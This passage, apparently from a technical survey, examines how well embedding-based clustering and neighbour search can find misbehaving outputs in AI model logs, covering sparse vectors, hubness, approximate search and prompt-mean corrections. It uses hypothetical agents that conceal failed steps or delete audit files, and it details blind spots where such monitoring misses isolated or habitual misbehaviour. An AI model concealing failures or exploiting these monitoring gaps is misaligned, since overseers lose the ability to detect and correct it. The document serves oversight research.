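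The last step of the proof uses both bounds at once, but for independent texts they contradict each other when m is large, so the theorem does not apply there. Dependent pairs, such as a query and the document it was written for, would avoid the contradiction, but the proof does not cover them because it multiplies the two probabilities, which assumes independence. Clustering compares arbitrary pairs from a collection, so independence is the natural assumption anyway.

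The result still fails without condition (c). Suppose every vector has half its share on the same coordinate and the other half on a coordinate of its own. Concentration is perfect and every pair overlaps with γ = 0.5. With π set to 0.5, Y is 2.83 and X is 1, so the formula gives a relative variance of at least 0.42, but every pair is exactly 1 apart, so the relative variance is zero. The overlap condition sets a minimum but no maximum, so an entry that all texts share satisfies it as well as an informative one does.

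The bounds for individual pairs are valid. Two vectors with overlap γ are at most √(2 − 2γ) apart. If two vectors have no top entries in common, and those entries hold a share α of each vector, they are at least √2 × (√α − √(1 − α)) apart. In the synthetic test these limits are 1.26 and 0.71, so they don't guarantee that overlapping pairs are closer together than separate ones. To guarantee that, the top entries would have to hold about 99% of each vector instead of 83%.

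### The check on real SPLADE vectors

Lakshman and colleagues also checked their conditions on SPLADE vectors from five search collections. The results support the concentration condition well. The top 18 to 24 entries held at least 85% of a query (95% for MS MARCO), and the top 72 to 144 entries did the same for more than 90% of documents. The table's values of Y follow from the constants that Lakshman and colleagues report.

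| Collection | Pairs whose top entries overlap | Smallest overlap, γ | Y | Farthest / nearest distance, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 52% | 0.0016 | 1.44 | 3.70 |
| TREC-COVID | 82% | 0.0024 | 4.00 | 4.73 |
| Natural Questions | 53% | 0.0014 | 1.55 | 2.95 |
| MS MARCO | 33% | 0.0005 | 1.53 | 3.30 |
| NFCorpus | 54% | 0.0012 | 1.58 | 2.40 |

Y is greater than √2 in every row, so the reported gaps between Y and X can't confirm the theorem. The gaps arise because the formula assumes overlap is vanishingly rare but uses measurements in which overlap is common. Lakshman and colleagues did not report checking condition (c). For MS MARCO, they raised the concentration parameters until the gap condition held.

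The overlap figures are more useful. On MS MARCO, two thirds of random query–document pairs shared no top entry. For the other third, the guaranteed overlap, γ, is tiny because it is the smallest positive value in the sample. A γ of 0.0005 lowers the maximum distance from 1.4142 to 1.4139. The synthetic test assumed an overlap of 0.2, more than eighty times the largest γ in the table.

The ratios in the last column are direct evidence that contrast survives on these collections. They are higher than the ratios for ColBERT's dense token vectors, although those were minimums over queries and these are means. If the vectors have length 1, as the theorem requires, a ratio of 2.4 means that the nearest document has a cosine of at least 0.83 with the query. Such a close match is useful for search, but it is little evidence of how the rest of the collection is arranged, which is what clustering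 depends on.

### Why contrast can survive anyway

Contrast can survive for a simpler reason, which needs no theorem about heavy entries. Suppose a collection has 20 equally common topics. Two texts on the same topic have a cosine of 0.5, which puts them at distance 1, and texts on different topics share nothing and are √2 apart. One pair in 20 is on the same topic, so

mean distance = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1.414 = 1.394

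variance = 0.05 × 0.95 × (1.414 − 1)² = 0.0081

relative variance = 0.0081 / 1.394² = 0.0042

The number of dimensions does not appear anywhere in this calculation. Adding a million unused words to the vocabulary would leave the relative variance at 0.0042. The number of topics does matter:

| Equal topics | Relative variance | Independent Gaussian dimensions with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015 | about 30 |
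| 20 | 0.0042 | about 120 |
| 100 | 0.00085 | about 590 |
| 1,000 | 0.000086 | about 5,800 |

Even in a collection with 1,000 topics, which scores very badly by this measure, a text that shares its topic with another is at distance 1 from it and √2 from texts on other topics, so its nearest neighbour is always right. Adding topics lowers the chance that a text has such a companion. Among 500 other texts spread over 1,000 topics, a text has at least one companion only 39% of the time. In the other 61% of cases, every distance is √2 and the nearest neighbour is arbitrary. This is always true of a one-off piece of misbehaviour, because by definition it has no companion.

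The example also breaks condition (c), because each topic's words stay prominent in 5% of texts as the vocabulary grows, whereas under condition (c) that share would approach zero. The popular dimensions in Lakshman and colleagues' synthetic generator may have preserved contrast in the same way. Sparse vectors keep their contrast when some entries recur often enough to link some texts but not all.

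Word counts from real documents seem to be in that range. Durrant and Kabán compared four text collections, whose vocabularies ranged from about 4,600 to 13,600 words, with three sets of gene-activity measurements of similar dimension. For each item, they divided the median squared distance to the other items by the squared distance to its nearest neighbor. In the most concentrated gene data, this ratio was never above 1.67. The text collections were much more spread out, even the one that still included stopwords. They suggest that text has relatively few irrelevant dimensions, whereas most genes may have nothing to do with the disease under study.

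Some of that spread may come from document length, because the paper does not mention scaling the vectors to equal length. Suppose each text activates about 100 entries at random, with the count following a Poisson distribution. As the vocabulary grows, overlaps disappear and the squared distance between two texts approaches the total number of entries they activate, about 200 with a standard deviation of 14. The relative variance of the squared distances therefore approaches 0.005 rather than zero, but only because texts differ in how many entries they activate. Scaling the vectors to length 1 removes this variation and leaves texts with no overlap tied at the same distance. Lopez Fune's sparse simulations differ because each entry is active with probability 0.05, so the number of active entries grows with the dimension.

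Word counts work less well on short agent messages than on scientific papers. A paper has thousands of words that might also appear in another paper, while a tool call may have only ten, half of them boilerplate. Clustering whole sessions instead of single steps increases the overlap.

### Concept activations

A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal activations with a few active features, called latents, out of many thousands. The resulting vectors are sparse, so they can suffer from both ties and empty overlap. Whether they do is an open question, because no one appears to have published measurements of relative variance or farthest-to-nearest ratios for these vectors.

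The related figures in this table give an idea of the scale. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained sparse autoencoders on a search model's embeddings and used the latents as if they were words. The last column is a simple estimate of how many entries two texts would share if all entries were equally common and independent.

| Vectors | Mean entries per text | Vocabulary | Shared entries by chance |
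|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 39 | 2,660,824 | 0.0006 |
| SPLADE | 92 | 30,522 | 0.27 |
| Latents, efficient version | 23 | 11,709 | 0.04 |
| Latents, larger version | 65 | 18,679 | 0.22 |

Park and colleagues found that some latents are active far more often than others, and that the frequent ones tend to be abstract and hard to interpret. If latents were equally common, most pairs of texts would tie, as they would with words. Park and colleagues therefore weight latents by inverse document frequency, as analysts do with words. With this weighting, matching on shared latents worked well for search. On MS MARCO, the larger version scored 0.368 on a measure that rewards placing a relevant passage near the top, compared with 0.340 for SPLADE and 0.183 for word matching. The original dense embeddings scored 0.411, so converting them to latents lost some information about which texts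 are close.

*ISBC* (2026) measured this kind of loss directly, on much smaller codes. It converts dense embeddings of news articles into 16 yes-or-no features, of which about six are active. Cosine distances between the codes correlated at 0.49 with those between the original embeddings. An article and its nearest neighbour in the dense space received identical codes 32% of the time, about 200 times as often as a random pair. Codes this short produce many exact matches, so these results don't indicate how often two texts would have no active latents in common when thousands are possible.

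The similarity measure also matters. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) records only whether each latent is present and compares texts by Jaccard similarity. Suppose two texts have 500 active latents each, and 300 of these are active in almost every text. If the texts share nothing else, they have in common 300 of the 700 latents active in either text, a similarity of 0.429. If they also share a latent for concealing an error, the similarity rises only to 301/699, or 0.431. Removing the 300 common latents would make the concealment latent the only source of similarity (1/399 rather than 0), but any pair with a few topical latents in common would still look more alike. A reviewer would have to give the concealment latent extra weight, which requires already knowing to look for concealment.

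## How far can a text's nearest neighbours be trusted?

Neighbour lists can be lopsided even when distances separate similar texts from dissimilar ones. In many collections, a few texts appear among the nearest neighbours of hundreds of others, while a large share appear in no list, a pattern called hubness. If a harmful output is in no other output's list, a reviewer who searches the neighbour lists of known outputs will not find it.

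### Hubs and antihubs

Hubness can be measured by counting how many texts have a given text among their k nearest neighbours. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) calls this count the k-occurrence. Each text has k nearest neighbours, so the average count is always k, but the counts can be very uneven. Texts with counts far above k are called hubs, and texts with a count of zero are called antihubs.

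The usual summary is the skewness of the counts, or k-skewness:

k-skewness = average of ((count − k) / σ)³

Here σ is the standard deviation of the counts. The k-skewness is 0 when the counts are symmetric around k and large when a few texts have very high counts. Radovanović and colleagues computed it for 10,000 random points with independent coordinates, using Euclidean distance and k = 5.

| Dimensions | Uniform coordinates | Normal coordinates |
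|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

They also examined 50 real data sets, including documents represented by word counts. Skewness rose with the number of coordinates (rank correlation 0.62), but less steeply than in the random data, because hubness depends on intrinsic dimension. For example, one set with 617 coordinates had an estimated intrinsic dimension of 14 and a skewness of only 1.1.

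### Why central texts become hubs

Points close to the mean of the data tend to become hubs. Suppose a collection has 10,000 texts with 100 independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A text's squared distance from the mean is then 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. For a query at exactly that average distance, the squared distance to another text x is

D² = 100 + |x|² − 20 × |x| × cos

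where |x| is the distance of x from the mean and cos is the cosine between the query and x. In 100 dimensions most cosines are close to 0, so D² is usually close to 100 + |x|². The query's ten nearest neighbours are the texts with D² below about 132. The table compares an average text with two that are two standard deviations closer to the mean or further from it. The last column is an estimate that treats every query as average.

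| Text x | Squared distance from mean | Typical D² | Cosine needed to enter the list | Expected lists out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 72 | 172 | 0.24 | about 90 |
| Average | 100 | 200 | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| Outlying | 128 | 228 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

A central text can enter a neighbour list with a much weaker resemblance to the query than an outlying text needs. Because central texts fill so many of the places, the typical text appears in only two or three lists, although the mean is 10. An outlying text will almost certainly be an antihub, which appears in few lists or none. The central text's advantage disappears when the data has only a few dimensions, because a text's neighbours are then much closer to it than the centre of the data is.

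Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (*GICDM*, 2026) point out that deleting the hubs doesn't help, because the next most central points then become hubs. They also show that having many dimensions doesn't by itself cause hubness. When they spread 20,000 points evenly over a sphere in 32 dimensions, no point was more central than any other and the hubs disappeared. They attribute hubness to uneven density, because a point's neighbours tend to lie on the side where the data are more crowded.

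Many text embeddings have length 1, so they lie on a sphere, but they are not spread evenly over it. If they share a component, texts that point close to its direction can become hubs. In a collection with well-separated clusters, most of a text's neighbours come from its own cluster, so each cluster can have its own hubs near its centre.

### How common hubs are among text embeddings

In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) studied Sentence-BERT, a model design that turns a sentence or longer text into one dense embedding. They trained 540 models, varying the base model, distance measure, normalisation and random seed, and also tested four ready-made ones. They judged the neighbours by predicting each text's topic from the topics of the texts closest to it.

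The ready-made models had k-skewness between 6.6 and 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, a set of discussion posts, but only about 2 on news articles and on questions from Yahoo Answers. A correction that combines normalisation with a method called mutual proximity reduced error rates on 20 Newsgroups from 29.5–32.4% to 27.2–30.0%, but changed little on the other two sets. Among the 540 trained models, the correction reduced errors in every case where k-skewness was above 3, so that threshold can serve as a rule of thumb for when to try it.

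The 20 Newsgroups dataset contained 268 posts that were empty or held only spaces. In the case Nielsen and Hansen describe, 252 of these posts appeared in no list of ten nearest neighbours, and 10 appeared in more than 100 lists each. This is likely because blank posts have identical embeddings. A search from one blank post finds 267 exact matches for ten places, and the software probably picks the same ten nearly every time.

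A few such items can dominate the k-skewness. Suppose 18,000 texts have counts with a standard deviation of 10 and a skewness of 2, as on the other two sets. Adding ten texts with counts of 260 raises the skewness to about 6.8, within the range for 20 Newsgroups. Agent logs also contain many duplicates, such as empty tool replies, so a reviewer should read the biggest hubs before correcting anything. Nielsen and Hansen also report the "robinhood score", which a few extreme items affect less. It is the share of places in the neighbour lists that would have to change for every text to appear equally often.

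In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for hubs among language models' internal vectors. They took 50,000 fragments of 20 words from each of three corpora. For each of five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, they represented a fragment by the vector the model computes at the fragment's last token. They counted a fragment as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others.

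The results varied greatly between models. For Pythia on one corpus, 404 hubs (0.8% of the fragments) filled about 15% of all places in the lists. For OLMo on another, 26 hubs filled less than 1%. Scaling the vectors to length 1 reduced Pythia's hubs from 404 to 156 and its k-skewness from 12.4 to 6.2. The reported k-skewness for Mistral's scaled vectors, 70.69 on all three corpora, looks like an error. That value would result if the same ten fragments filled every list, but the most lists any fragment is reported to appear in is 596.

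Nielsen and colleagues looked at examples and found hubs in the nearest-neighbour lists of fragments with unrelated meanings, so they consider these hubs a nuisance. But a model uses the last-token vector to predict the next word, and the fragments often stop mid-sentence, so two fragments about different things could be close because similar words are likely to follow them. Embedding models trained to compare whole texts might produce fewer such hubs.

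Some hubs are legitimate. Nielsen and colleagues also treated each model's most probable next tokens as the neighbours of a text fragment. The hubs were common tokens such as "the" and commas, and tokens that were more frequent in the corpus tended to be neighbours of more fragments. On one corpus, Pythia's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub, compared with 28% for other tokens. *NeighborRetr* (2025), a study of searching for images with text, also tries to reduce only the bad hubs. In a log collection, a standard refusal might be a good hub, because it really does resemble hundreds of other refusals.

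Salvy and colleagues give the clearest counts of antihubs, but for images and music rather than text. Across 17 combinations of embedding model and data set, 9% to 31% of items were antihubs, meaning that they appeared in no other item's list of five nearest neighbours. Without hubness, fewer than 1% would be. The 1% of items listed most often appeared 4 to 17 times as often as the average item. Hubness therefore remains common in modern learned embeddings, but these percentages may not apply to text, since they varied threefold even among image collections. Comparable counts for current text embedding models are hard to find, but a team can obtain its own from a sample of 20,000 outputs by computing about 200 million distances.

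### Searching, scoring outliers and building graphs

When a reviewer looks up the ten outputs most similar to a harmful one, hubs may fill several of those places, and a related output that is an antihub will not appear. Longer lists help somewhat. With 100 neighbours instead of ten, the outlying text in the Gaussian example would appear in about one list out of 10,000.

A reviewer can also find antihubs by searching in reverse, for outputs that have the known harmful output in their neighbour lists. An antihub has its own list, which may include the harmful output even though the harmful output's list does not include the antihub. This search requires a list for every output, and it returns too many results if the known output is a hub. A reviewer can instead retrieve everything within a fixed distance of the known output. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubness does not occur in graphs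 built this way, because if one text is within the limit of another, the reverse is also true. However, the limit has to suit the embedding model and the collection, and an isolated output may have no neighbours within it.

Outlier detection often scores a text by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, so an antihub can score highly even though no search returns it. In the Gaussian example, the distance to the tenth neighbour is about 10.5 for the central text, 11.5 for the average one and 12.4 for the outlying one, so the score mainly measures distance from the mean. In real logs, an unusual language or file format might raise the score just as unusual behaviour would, while a harmful output in ordinary wording could get a low score. Any behaviour that recurs in more than k nearly identical outputs also gets a low score, because those outputs are one another's nearest neighbours.

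Counts could also serve as an outlier score, with antihubs as the possible outliers. But if 10% of a million outputs were antihubs, the share in the image and music collections with the least hubness, the reviewer would have 100,000 possible outliers with the same score.

Some clustering methods start from a graph that links each text to its nearest neighbours. Most links to a hub go only one way. If each text lists its 10 nearest neighbours and a hub appears in 300 of those lists, at least 290 of those texts are not in the hub's own list. *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues, 2012) explains that these one-way links are harmful when a text's nearest neighbour is a hub whose own nearest neighbour belongs to a different class. The hub can then connect groups that should be separate.

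Keeping only mutual links removes these connections, but it also leaves every antihub with no links. Keeping links that go in either direction reconnects the antihubs, often to hubs. K-means doesn't use neighbour lists, so it avoids this particular problem.

### What approximate search adds

For large collections, most software finds neighbours approximately, often with HNSW, which links nearby texts in a graph with several layers. A search starts in the sparsest layer, repeatedly moves to the linked text closest to the query, and continues down to the layer that contains every text.

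Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025), in *Down with the Hierarchy*, compared HNSW with a version that has only the bottom layer. On high-dimensional collections from a set of 13 benchmarks, with up to 100 million vectors, the two were about equally fast and accurate. The single-layer version needed 38–39% less peak memory during construction on two of the largest collections. They propose that well-connected hubs serve the same purpose as the upper layers, because searches reach these hubs early and move from there to the right region. In support, they found that as dimensions increased, searches using Euclidean distance visited some points far more often than others, but this pattern was much weaker with cosine distance.

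Hubs are therefore useful to the search program, but antihubs may become impossible to find. Each text in the graph can keep only a limited number of links, so the program may drop links to an outlying text as closer texts arrive. If no links to it remain, the search cannot reach it, even with a query that matches it exactly.

Accuracy tests might not reveal that a search program misses antihubs. They usually measure recall, the share of true nearest neighbours that the program finds. When the queries come from the collection itself, an antihub is never a true neighbour, so failing to find it does not lower recall. A better test is to search for every output by its own vector and count the outputs that the program fails to return.

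An ordinary computer can do an exact search for the nearest neighbours of a single harmful output in seconds. Comparing its vector of 3,072 numbers with a million others takes about three billion multiplications. Finding neighbours for all million outputs takes about 500 billion vector comparisons, which makes approximate search attractive.

### Correcting the neighbour lists

Centring (subtracting the average vector from every text) changes cosines but not Euclidean distances, so it helps only if the vectors are then scaled to length 1 or compared by cosine. In the Gaussian example, all three texts then have the same chance of entering a list, because only the angle to the query matters. Centring takes very little computation, but an uneven collection stays uneven, and each cluster can still have its own hubs.

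Nielsen and Hansen's normalisation, f-norm, ranks the texts on each coordinate and replaces their values with random draws from a standard normal distribution, in the same order. It then scales each vector to length 1. In their simulation with heavily skewed coordinates, f-norm reduced the k-skewness from 19.3 to 0.34. But it also gives all coordinates the same variance, so a mostly noisy coordinate counts as much as an informative one. Nielsen and Hansen suspect that when hubness is low, f-norm harms what the model has learned more than it helps.

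Mutual proximity, which Schnitzer and colleagues introduced, replaces the distance between x and y with a measure of how close each is from the other's point of view:

MP(x, y) = share of texts that are farther from x than y is, and also farther from y than x is

Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 texts, a hub is the fifth closest text to text x, but x is only the 300th closest to the hub. About 995 texts are farther from x than the hub is, and about 700 are farther from the hub than x is, so the mutual proximity of x and the hub is at most 0.70. Another text, b, and x are each other's 20th closest text. Their mutual proximity is at least 0.96, so b moves ahead of the hub in x's list of neighbours.

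In a two-dimensional test with a tight group inside a loose one, mutual proximity raised the share of nearest neighbours from the correct group from 96.4% to 100%. Nielsen and Hansen found that it removed the blank-post hubs on 20 Newsgroups only if they applied f-norm first. Calculating mutual proximity exactly requires the distances between all pairs of texts, although distances to a sample can be enough.

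Local scaling divides each distance by a measure of how far apart neighbours usually are around the two texts:

scaled distance = distance / √(μₓ × μᵧ)

where μₓ is the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours. In the Gaussian example, the outlying text is typically 15% farther from the query than the central text is. Using the distances to the tenth neighbour in place of μ, one round of scaling reduces this difference to about 6%. Repeating the scaling reduces it further. Schnitzer and colleagues cite an image-search experiment in which scaling of this kind reduced the most frequent image from 1,062 appearances in top-ten lists to 54.

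Salvy and colleagues compared several corrections on their image and music embeddings. For corrections that need a neighbourhood size, they used the size that reduced hubs most.

| Correction | Top 1% of items, compared with average | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 times | 20% |
| Scaling vectors to length 1 | 6.0 times | 12% |
| Mutual proximity, assuming normal distances | 4.5 times | 8% |
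| Local scaling, one round | 3.1 times | 3% |
| Local scaling, repeated | 1.7 times | under 1% |

These numbers measure how evenly items appear in the lists, not whether the neighbours are correct. However, Salvy and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which such methods consistently improved nearest-neighbour classification.

Shared-neighbour similarity dates from 1973. It compares two texts by the overlap between their neighbour lists, so if they share four of ten neighbours, their similarity is 0.4. A hub in a text's neighbour list counts as close only if the hub's own neighbours are also neighbours of that text. However, unrelated texts can share hubs, and three shared hubs would give two such texts a similarity of 0.3. With lists of k neighbours, the measure also has only k + 1 possible values, which produces many ties. Salvy and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so its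 effect on hubness is harder to judge from their results.

All of these methods except centring and f-norm need neighbour lists or pairwise distances, so the exact versions take about four times as long when the collection doubles. *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) offers faster approximations whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the collection, and it can combine these with HNSW. But if the program corrects only the candidates that HNSW returns, it cannot recover an output that HNSW missed.

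Local scaling can also hide the isolated outputs that monitoring is meant to find, because it shrinks the distances around texts in sparse regions. Salvy and colleagues used scaling to check whether generated images resembled real ones, and found that without an additional filter it made unrealistic images appear closer to the real ones than they were. A monitoring team can use scaled distances to search for similar outputs or build a graph, but should keep the original distances for outlier scores.

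## Is generated text harder to group than human text?

Model outputs are probably harder to group by behaviour than human text, but repeated prompts seem to matter more than machine authorship. Researchers usually test clustering on news articles, forum posts or web pages, which many people wrote for different reasons. A log of model outputs may come from a handful of models answering the same prompts (the instructions and requests a model receives) thousands of times. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other whatever the model did, and that resemblance can outweigh the difference between good and bad behaviour.

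### Templates and near-duplicates

Models often decline requests with a stock sentence. If the sentence doesn't mention the request, refusals on every topic have almost the same embedding and are easy to group. Refusals that restate the request are closer to other outputs on the same topic, so a group labelled "refusals" may contain only some of the refusals in the collection.

Large numbers of copies also influence where clusters form. Suppose 1,000 copies of a template are at a squared distance of 0.5 from the nearest k-means centre. They add 500 to the total that k-means minimises, while 79 bad steps at the same distance add only 39.5. Moving a centre to the template therefore reduces the total far more than moving one to the bad steps. In HDBSCAN, a text with at least m exact copies has an m-th neighbour at distance zero, so any template with enough copies to reach the minimum cluster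 size can become its own cluster. A reviewer may then face a long list of groups that each contain copies of a single sentence.

Analysts can merge exact copies and keep a count. Merging near-duplicates is riskier. "Deleted 14 files from the cache folder" and "Deleted 14 files from the audit folder" are nearly identical, but only the second might be evidence of sabotage.

### Similarity within and between models

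In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much models repeat themselves and each other. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers per model to each request. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, while random pairs from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

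Much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models in Jiang and colleagues' wider study. They compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. For 50 prompts, they used clusters to decide which answers differed, and the median cosine similarity between answers in different clusters was 0.72. For 15 prompts, a language model labelled the main idea of each answer from its text alone, and the median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in general exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity.

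Given these results, a fixed similarity threshold is a poor test of whether two answers do the same thing. Schaeffer and colleagues describe cosine similarity as only a modest predictor of whether two answers share an idea. They also found that a model's style has almost no effect on similarity when the topics differ. Answers to different prompts had a cosine of 0.111 if they came from the same model and 0.109 if they came from different models. Clustering mixed traffic is therefore unlikely to separate models by style alone. Style may matter more among answers to the same prompt, but we can't tell from these data.

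Neither study includes human answers to the same prompts, so it is unknown whether people's answers would be more varied or easier to group. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but discarded it because they suspected most submissions were AI-written.

### Does uniformity leave fewer directions?

Less variety could help clustering if it meant the data varied in fewer directions. An often-cited result seems to support this. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) found that human text in several alphabet-based languages had an average intrinsic dimension of about 9, and that the average for generated text was about 1.5 lower.

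They took texts of about 300 tokens and used a language model to compute a vector for each token. They then joined random subsets of a text's tokens into the shortest possible tree and measured how its total length L grew with the number of tokens n:

L ∝ n^(1 − 1/d)

Here d is the estimated dimension. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the length by 1.85 if d is 9 and by 1.82 if d is 7.5. The difference is small, but it was consistent enough to separate human text from generated text. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a review of detection methods, lists the generators as GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and OPT-13B.

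Newer models have not shown the same gap. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2024) compared human and generated text from Wikipedia, Reddit and Stack Exchange. Text from an older GPT-3.5 model again had a lower dimension than human text, but text from GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a higher one. Genre also has a larger effect than authorship. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) covered about 170,000 human and generated texts and found average dimensions of 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical writing and up to 10.5 for fiction and opinion. The 2023 study had found almost no difference between genres.

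Even a stable gap would be weak evidence about clustering, because these studies measure the tokens within one text. A log with 1,000 copies of a complicated story has an intrinsic dimension of zero as a collection, even if the story itself has a high one. The measure may still help find broken outputs. Pedashenko and colleagues report extremely low values for text stuck in a loop and extremely high values for disconnected fragments. They excluded texts under 150 tokens because the estimates were unstable, and that cutoff would rule out many agent steps.

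Schaeffer and colleagues provide more relevant evidence from whole collections. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics and collected 750 answers per topic. Covering 90% of the variance within a topic took 60 to 110 perpendicular directions. Answers about time were among the most tightly packed, and 80.5% compared time to a river. But their small differences were spread over many directions. Time ranked first among the 12 topics on one measure of how many directions the variation uses and second on another.

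Tight packing harms clustering when the difference a reviewer cares about shrinks more than the other differences do. If every distance were halved instead, each text would keep the same neighbours and the best k-means grouping would stay the same. Uniform collections may also lack obvious boundaries between groups. On 2,150 of Jiang and colleagues' answers to the prompt about time, three clustering methods found 4, 5 and 42 groups.

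### Length and tool output

Model outputs range in length from one-line refusals to the agent transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied, which are many millions of tokens long. The wording of a request also greatly affects length. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their metaphor prompt in five ways, the median answer length ranged from 0.74 to 3 times that of the original prompt.

A common way to embed a text is to average its token vectors, and a long passage of code or tool output can then dominate the result. Suppose an agent's step contains 4,950 tokens of test results and 50 tokens about what the agent did. For simplicity, let each part have an average vector of length 1, with unrelated parts perpendicular to each other. The whole step then has the vector

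0.99 × test results + 0.01 × action

Two steps with the same test results but different actions have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, while two steps with the same action but unrelated test results have a cosine similarity of 0.0001. Embedding models trained to compare texts may weight tokens less crudely, but they have a maximum input length, so they may not process the end of a long step.

Averaging also treats short and long texts differently. If token vectors varied independently, an average of 20 tokens would typically be 10 times as far from the collection's mean as an average of 2,000 tokens. Long texts could then become hubs, and short ones could look like outliers. The effect is weaker in practice because the tokens of a text share a topic. One remedy is to embed the agent's own words separately from the tool output, although a command may be hard to judge without the output that prompted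 it.

### Two tasks and two behaviours

Suppose many agents receive one of two tasks, repairing a failing software test or writing a sales report. In each task, half the agents admit that a step failed and half conceal it. Let each output's embedding be the sum of four perpendicular parts, whose squared lengths add up to 1:

- 0.10 that all outputs share
- 0.60 that depends on the task
- 0.10 that depends on the behaviour
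- 0.20 that is unique to the output

Each task and each behaviour has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, so the cosine between two outputs is the sum of the parts they share. These values are assumptions, but they produce cosines close to the measured ones (0.70 to 0.80 for outputs from the same task and 0.10 to 0.20 for outputs from different tasks).

| Pair of outputs | Cosine | Squared distance |
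|---|---|---|
| Same task, same behaviour | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Same task, opposite behaviour | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Different task, same behaviour | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| Different task, opposite behaviour | 0.10 | 1.80 |

An output that conceals a failed repair is much closer to an honest output on the same task than to one that conceals a failure in a sales report. K-means with two groups will therefore separate the outputs by task. The average squared distance from an output to the centre of its group is 0.55 with a single group, 0.50 when the outputs are split by behaviour, and 0.25 when they are split by task.

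With four groups, k-means could separate every combination of task and behaviour. But a real log may contain hundreds of tasks, and k-means would usually fit the data better by separating another two tasks than by separating honest from dishonest outputs within one task.

### Removing the prompt's share

The most direct remedy is to cluster the answers to each prompt separately, so that the task doesn't vary within each clustering. This requires more reading. If 1,000 prompts each produced six groups, a reviewer who read 20 texts per group would have to read 120,000 texts. The reviewer would also have to notice when groups under different prompts show the same behaviour.

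Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, compare answers without using embedding distances. They run the same prompt many times, map equivalent answers by hand to a short list of outcomes, and compare how often each outcome occurs under different conditions. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the outcomes' shares. If 2% of answers change from refusing to complying, the distance is 0.02. The method can therefore detect a small change in behaviour even when the wording barely changes, but someone has to define the outcomes, and rare ones may never appear. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers has only a 39% chance of showing up in 500.

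To compare behaviour across prompts, an analyst can subtract each prompt's average:

corrected vector = answer's vector − mean vector of all answers to that prompt

In the two-task example, this removes the shared part and the task part. The squared distance is then 0.40 between outputs with the same behaviour and 0.60 between outputs with opposite behaviours, whichever tasks they come from. K-means with two groups would now separate honest from dishonest outputs.

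This correction works so well partly because both behaviours are equally common in each task. Suppose instead that 99% of agents conceal failures in the repair task but only 1% do in the sales task. After correction, the typical concealing agent in the repair task has almost the same position as the typical honest agent in the sales task, apart from the part unique to each output. The correction shows how an answer differs from what is usual for its prompt, so it hides misbehaviour that is usual. If a model conceals the failure every time, the correction removes all trace of the concealment. Subtracting the average of another model's answers to the same prompt would keep the concealment detectable, provided the other model behaves differently.

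The correction also needs several answers per prompt. Subtracting the average from a single answer leaves zero, and subtracting it from two answers always leaves exact opposites. Evaluations often repeat prompts, but real users rarely send identical requests. Grouping similar requests and subtracting each group's average would remove only part of the task difference. The example assumes that concealment shifts the embedding in the same direction in both tasks, which may not be true of code and business prose.

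Kuznetsov and colleagues tested a stricter correction, LEACE, for detecting AI-written text on unfamiliar subjects. LEACE projects embeddings so that all labelled classes have the same average and no linear classifier can tell them apart better than a constant guess. Removing information about the top-level grammar of sentences raised average accuracy from 73.0% to 75.1%, but most other removals changed it by less than a percentage point. If the classes were prompts, LEACE would delete every direction in which the prompt averages differ, including any behavioural differences along those directions, and could delete the entire embedding if there were more prompts than coordinates.

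Other approaches change the representation itself, by summarising outputs without their task details or keeping only selected concepts.

### Grouping by meaning and mechanism

Two answers with similar wording can also come from different internal computations. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, June 2026) presents a method that groups many answers to one prompt by both meaning and mechanism. They tested it mainly on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, with 300 ambiguous questions and 500 different answers to each.

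Each answer gets two vectors. The first is an ordinary dense embedding of its meaning. For the second, they use transcoders, networks that imitate parts of the model with a small number of active features. They estimate how much each feature that is active in the prompt raises or lowers the model's score for each token of the answer, then average over the answer. The grouping minimises

H + β × (γ × D_meaning + (1 − γ) × D_mechanism)

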